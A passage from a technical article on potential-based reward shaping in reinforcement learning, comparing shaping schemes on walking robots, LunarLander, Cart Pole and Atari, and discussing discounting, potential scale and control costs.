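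The sizes of the rewards explain much of this. At the tuned weights, the direct hints can add 11 points per step to the 15 available for the task. The potential version used plain differences and a learner with γ = 0.99, so by the identity in the section on discounting, its lasting reward for good posture is only 1 per cent of the potential, or at most 0.06 points per step. Multiplying the upright hint's weight by ten raises the direct reward for standing straight to 50 points per step, but it raises the lasting reward in the potential version to only 0.1.

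These hints corrected the inward-turned legs, so their insensitivity to weight doesn't mean they had no effect. But the experiment covers only one robot, one algorithm and three hints about posture, so it doesn't show that potentials suit every reward term. The direct version came closer to a body height of 0.6 metres, and may be better for a designer who wants exactly that height.

### Why the strict form can train worse

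Jeon and colleagues first used the discounted form that the theorem requires, but it made learning unstable. They then set γ to 1 in the shaping term and kept γ = 0.99 for the learner. They report, without giving figures, that training then converged far faster and more stably, and they acknowledge that the change technically gives up the theorem's guarantee.

They point to earlier work by Grześ and Kudenko, who found that the discount can change both the size and the sign of a shaping reward. BipedalWalker's potential shows how. A typical walking step raises Φ by about 0.26 points. If the robot is at Φ = 100 and γ = 0.99, the strict form gives

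0.99 × 100.26 − 100 = −0.74

for a step forward and −1.00 for standing still. Walking is still better by 0.26, but both rewards are negative. Forward steps at this speed would start to earn negative rewards a little over one unit into the 84-unit course. An agent that has only tried walking could reasonably, at first, rate it below actions it has not tried.

Adding a constant to the potential can fix the sign without changing which states it favours. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* works out how large the constant should be. To raise the reward on every ordinary step by b, the designer adds

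b / (γ − 1)

to the potential of every state except the final ones, which stay at zero. The best b depends on the task's usual reward per step, r, and on the learner's initial value estimate, Q₀:

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

With this choice, a step looks better than an untried action if it raises the potential enough, and worse if it lowers the potential. But for any smooth potential, some changes are too small for this comparison to have the right sign.

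The paper tests this on three small tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and receives −1 per step, so the formula gives b ≈ 1 for initial estimates near zero. Over ten runs per setting, b = 1 produced the best policies, and only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives +1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, shifts of zero or below sped up learning, while positive shifts left performance near zero.

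The final step accounts for the difference. At γ = 0.99, b = 1 lowers the potential of every nonterminal state by 100. The final potential is zero, so ending the episode earns about 100 points. The optimal policy stays the same, because an agent that continues forever collects an extra point per step, worth 100 after discounting. But an untrained agent has not yet learned to predict those later points. The bonus for ending the episode therefore leads it to the goal in Mountain Car but rewards it for dropping the pole in Cart Pole.

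Walkers resemble Cart Pole in this respect, because most early episodes end in a fall. Time limits can cause the same problem. In a grid task with −1 per step, the agent learned very fast in some runs with the correct shift, but in others it got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

### A potential made from video

A potential can help more when it contains detailed knowledge of the movement. *Learning to Run with Reward Shaping from Video Data* (Malysheva, Shpilman and Kudenko, ALA 2018 workshop) used the Learning to Run competition task from the previous section. The task's own reward was already a progress difference, the distance covered minus the strain on the simulated muscles.

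Their baseline was DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, with improvements from the leading competition entries. They added velocities and accelerations to the observations, trained on mirror images of each run, and made the agent hold each action for three steps. The potential depended on how close the simulated knees and feet were to their positions in a video. For each body part, it was the inverse of the squared distance between the two positions, so halving the distance quadrupled the potential.

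After 12 hours of training, the agent with the potential ran about twice as fast as the baseline, and it was still clearly ahead after 24 hours. Malysheva and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. But they had picked the best of three videos and the best of three distance formulas on the same task, which could make the gain look somewhat larger than it would on a new task.

They then tested a poor demonstration by replacing the human runner with a baseline agent trained for 12 hours. The new agent matched the baseline at 12 hours, and after 20 hours it ran more than twice as fast as the demonstrator. The poor demonstration therefore did little harm, which is consistent with the theorem.

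But even without any guarantee, an agent can outrun a weak model if the reward for distance is large enough compared with the reward for imitation. To isolate the benefit of the potential form, Malysheva and colleagues would have had to train another agent with the same similarity score added directly to its reward. Their result does show that information about a running gait can speed up learning, and that the gain can be much larger than what Jeon and colleagues got from general advice about posture.

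### LunarLander and BipedalWalker with new rewards

The rewards in LunarLander and BipedalWalker already use differences, so replacing them tests one choice of potential against another. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method named HPRS. The designer lists safety requirements, one target and some comfort requirements, such as a level hull. HPRS scores each from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by the scores of all the more important requirements, and adds the products to get the potential. A robot that violates its only safety requirement therefore gets no credit for progress or comfort.

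The agent receives the plain change in this potential, plus 1 point for reaching the target. Berducci and colleagues trained agents with SAC on ten random seeds and tested the policies in 50 random episodes. Their version of LunarLander had an obstacle near the pad.

| Task | Reward | Stayed safe | Stayed safe and reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander with obstacle | original | 98% | 72% |
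| | HPRS | 91% | 91% |
| BipedalWalker | original | 99% | 99% |
| | HPRS | 96% | 96% |
| BipedalWalker, hardcore | original | 84% | 29% |
| | HPRS | 85% | 85% |

On the normal walking course, the original reward did as well as the new one. On the hardcore course, agents trained with the original reward neither fell nor finished in 55 per cent of episodes. Berducci and colleagues say HPRS provides a more effective learning signal within the training budget, which was 3 million steps for this task. In LunarLander, some of the safe failures may be landings away from the pad, for which the original reward still gives +100.

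HPRS also removes the original motor penalty, replaces the fixed −100 for a fall and changes the scale of the reward, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The comparison also measures success by the same requirements that HPRS uses to build its potential, although reaching the end of the course without falling is a fair test of any walker.

Berducci and colleagues state that HPRS preserves the optimal policy in the undiscounted case. That guarantee also requires a final potential of zero, as the first section explained, but in HPRS a robot that finishes the course or runs out of time keeps its last potential. The comfort terms affected what the agents learned. In BipedalWalker, the hull angle stayed within its comfort range 80 per cent of the time with them and 33 per cent without. Some of this effect may arise because the kept potential and the plain difference make comfort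 a small part of the objective.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem compares the best possible policies, but training produces whichever policy the agent has reached when the data run out. An agent can learn very differently under two rewards, even if they have the same best policy.

In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 to walk at commanded speeds on four kinds of terrain. A language model compared pairs of runs for velocity tracking, stability and smoothness, and a neural network learned from these comparisons to score each state. The agent's entire reward was the change in this score.

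The discount identity implies that rewarding the score and rewarding its change would rank all policies in the same order if the run were endless and the score were fixed and bounded. But when Chen and colleagues rewarded the score directly, the robot learned more slowly and finished with much worse performance on every terrain over five runs.

Chen and colleagues also applied the difference form to two other rewards, one that a language model wrote as code and one learned from a single overall judgement of each pair. With these rewards, it often made training unstable or caused an early plateau. They attribute this to flaws in the rewards but did not test that explanation separately. Their setting also departs from the ideal one because the scoring network keeps changing and real episodes end. Even so, the difference form helped one reward and hurt two others, so it doesn't alone determine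 how well training goes.

One reason is exploration, since an agent learns only about the movements it tries, and a reward may have several good solutions. In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) trained the Control Suite's two-legged walker with a reward for torso speed. Agents that learned only from their own experience scooted along with the torso dragging on the ground. When the researchers mixed in movements from a controller that plans ahead with a model of the physics, so that these made up 25 per cent of the stored experience, all five agents trained with SAC and all five trained with TD3 walked upright. The reward function was identical and the returns were similar, so a designer could not have predicted the gait from a guarantee that the optimum had not changed.

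The scale of the potential also matters. Multiplying Φ by 1000 doesn't change the optimal policy, but it makes the shaping rewards a thousand times larger, so the task's own reward is harder to learn from. If the training program divides all rewards by their standard deviation, the task's reward becomes tiny.

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with a potential equal to the agent's current value estimate times a constant, η. They tried values of η from 0 to 10 on 40 Atari games, with five runs for each setting, and about 2 worked best overall. Their proof that learning converges covers positive values of η only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 that limit is about 0.005, roughly 400 times smaller than the best setting.

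Wiewiora showed that a potential acts like a set of initial value estimates, but the result concerns a learner that stores a separate value for every action in every state. Correcting a neural network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so a misleading potential can distort the values of states the agent has never visited.

### Costs that should not cancel

A designer could put even a control cost into difference form by including the last action in the state and using minus its cost as the potential. Each step would then charge for the current action and refund the charge for the previous one. Suppose two HalfCheetah gaits cover these distances in a full episode:

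| | Gentle gait | Violent gait |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 300 m | 305 m |
| Forward reward | 6000 | 6100 |
| Control cost per step | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Return with the ordinary cost | 5950 | 5700 |
| Return with the cost as a difference | 5999.95 | 6099.60 |

With the ordinary torque penalty, the gentle gait scores 250 points higher than the violent one. In difference form, only the penalty for the last action remains, and the violent gait scores higher. The strict form with a final potential of zero would remove that penalty too, so it can't reward using less torque.

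Jeon and colleagues therefore kept their penalties for torque, abrupt actions and early termination outside the potential. Such penalties still need large enough weights to have an effect. In *Acrobotics* (2025), which tested four-legged robots on obstacle courses, removing penalties with very small weights barely affected performance, but the torque penalty did limit the robot's joint acceleration.

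The same reasoning applies to posture. If staying upright is only a hint about how to run, a potential lets the agent lean when leaning helps. If the robot must stay upright because it carries a camera or a tray, the designer should penalize the lean on every step, rather than once as BipedalWalker does.

Terms outside the potential are useful because they change what is optimal, but they need more care for the same reason. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus on every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which route the agent prefers. A penalty on every step can instead favour shorter episodes, as with the agent that learned to leave its room quickly.
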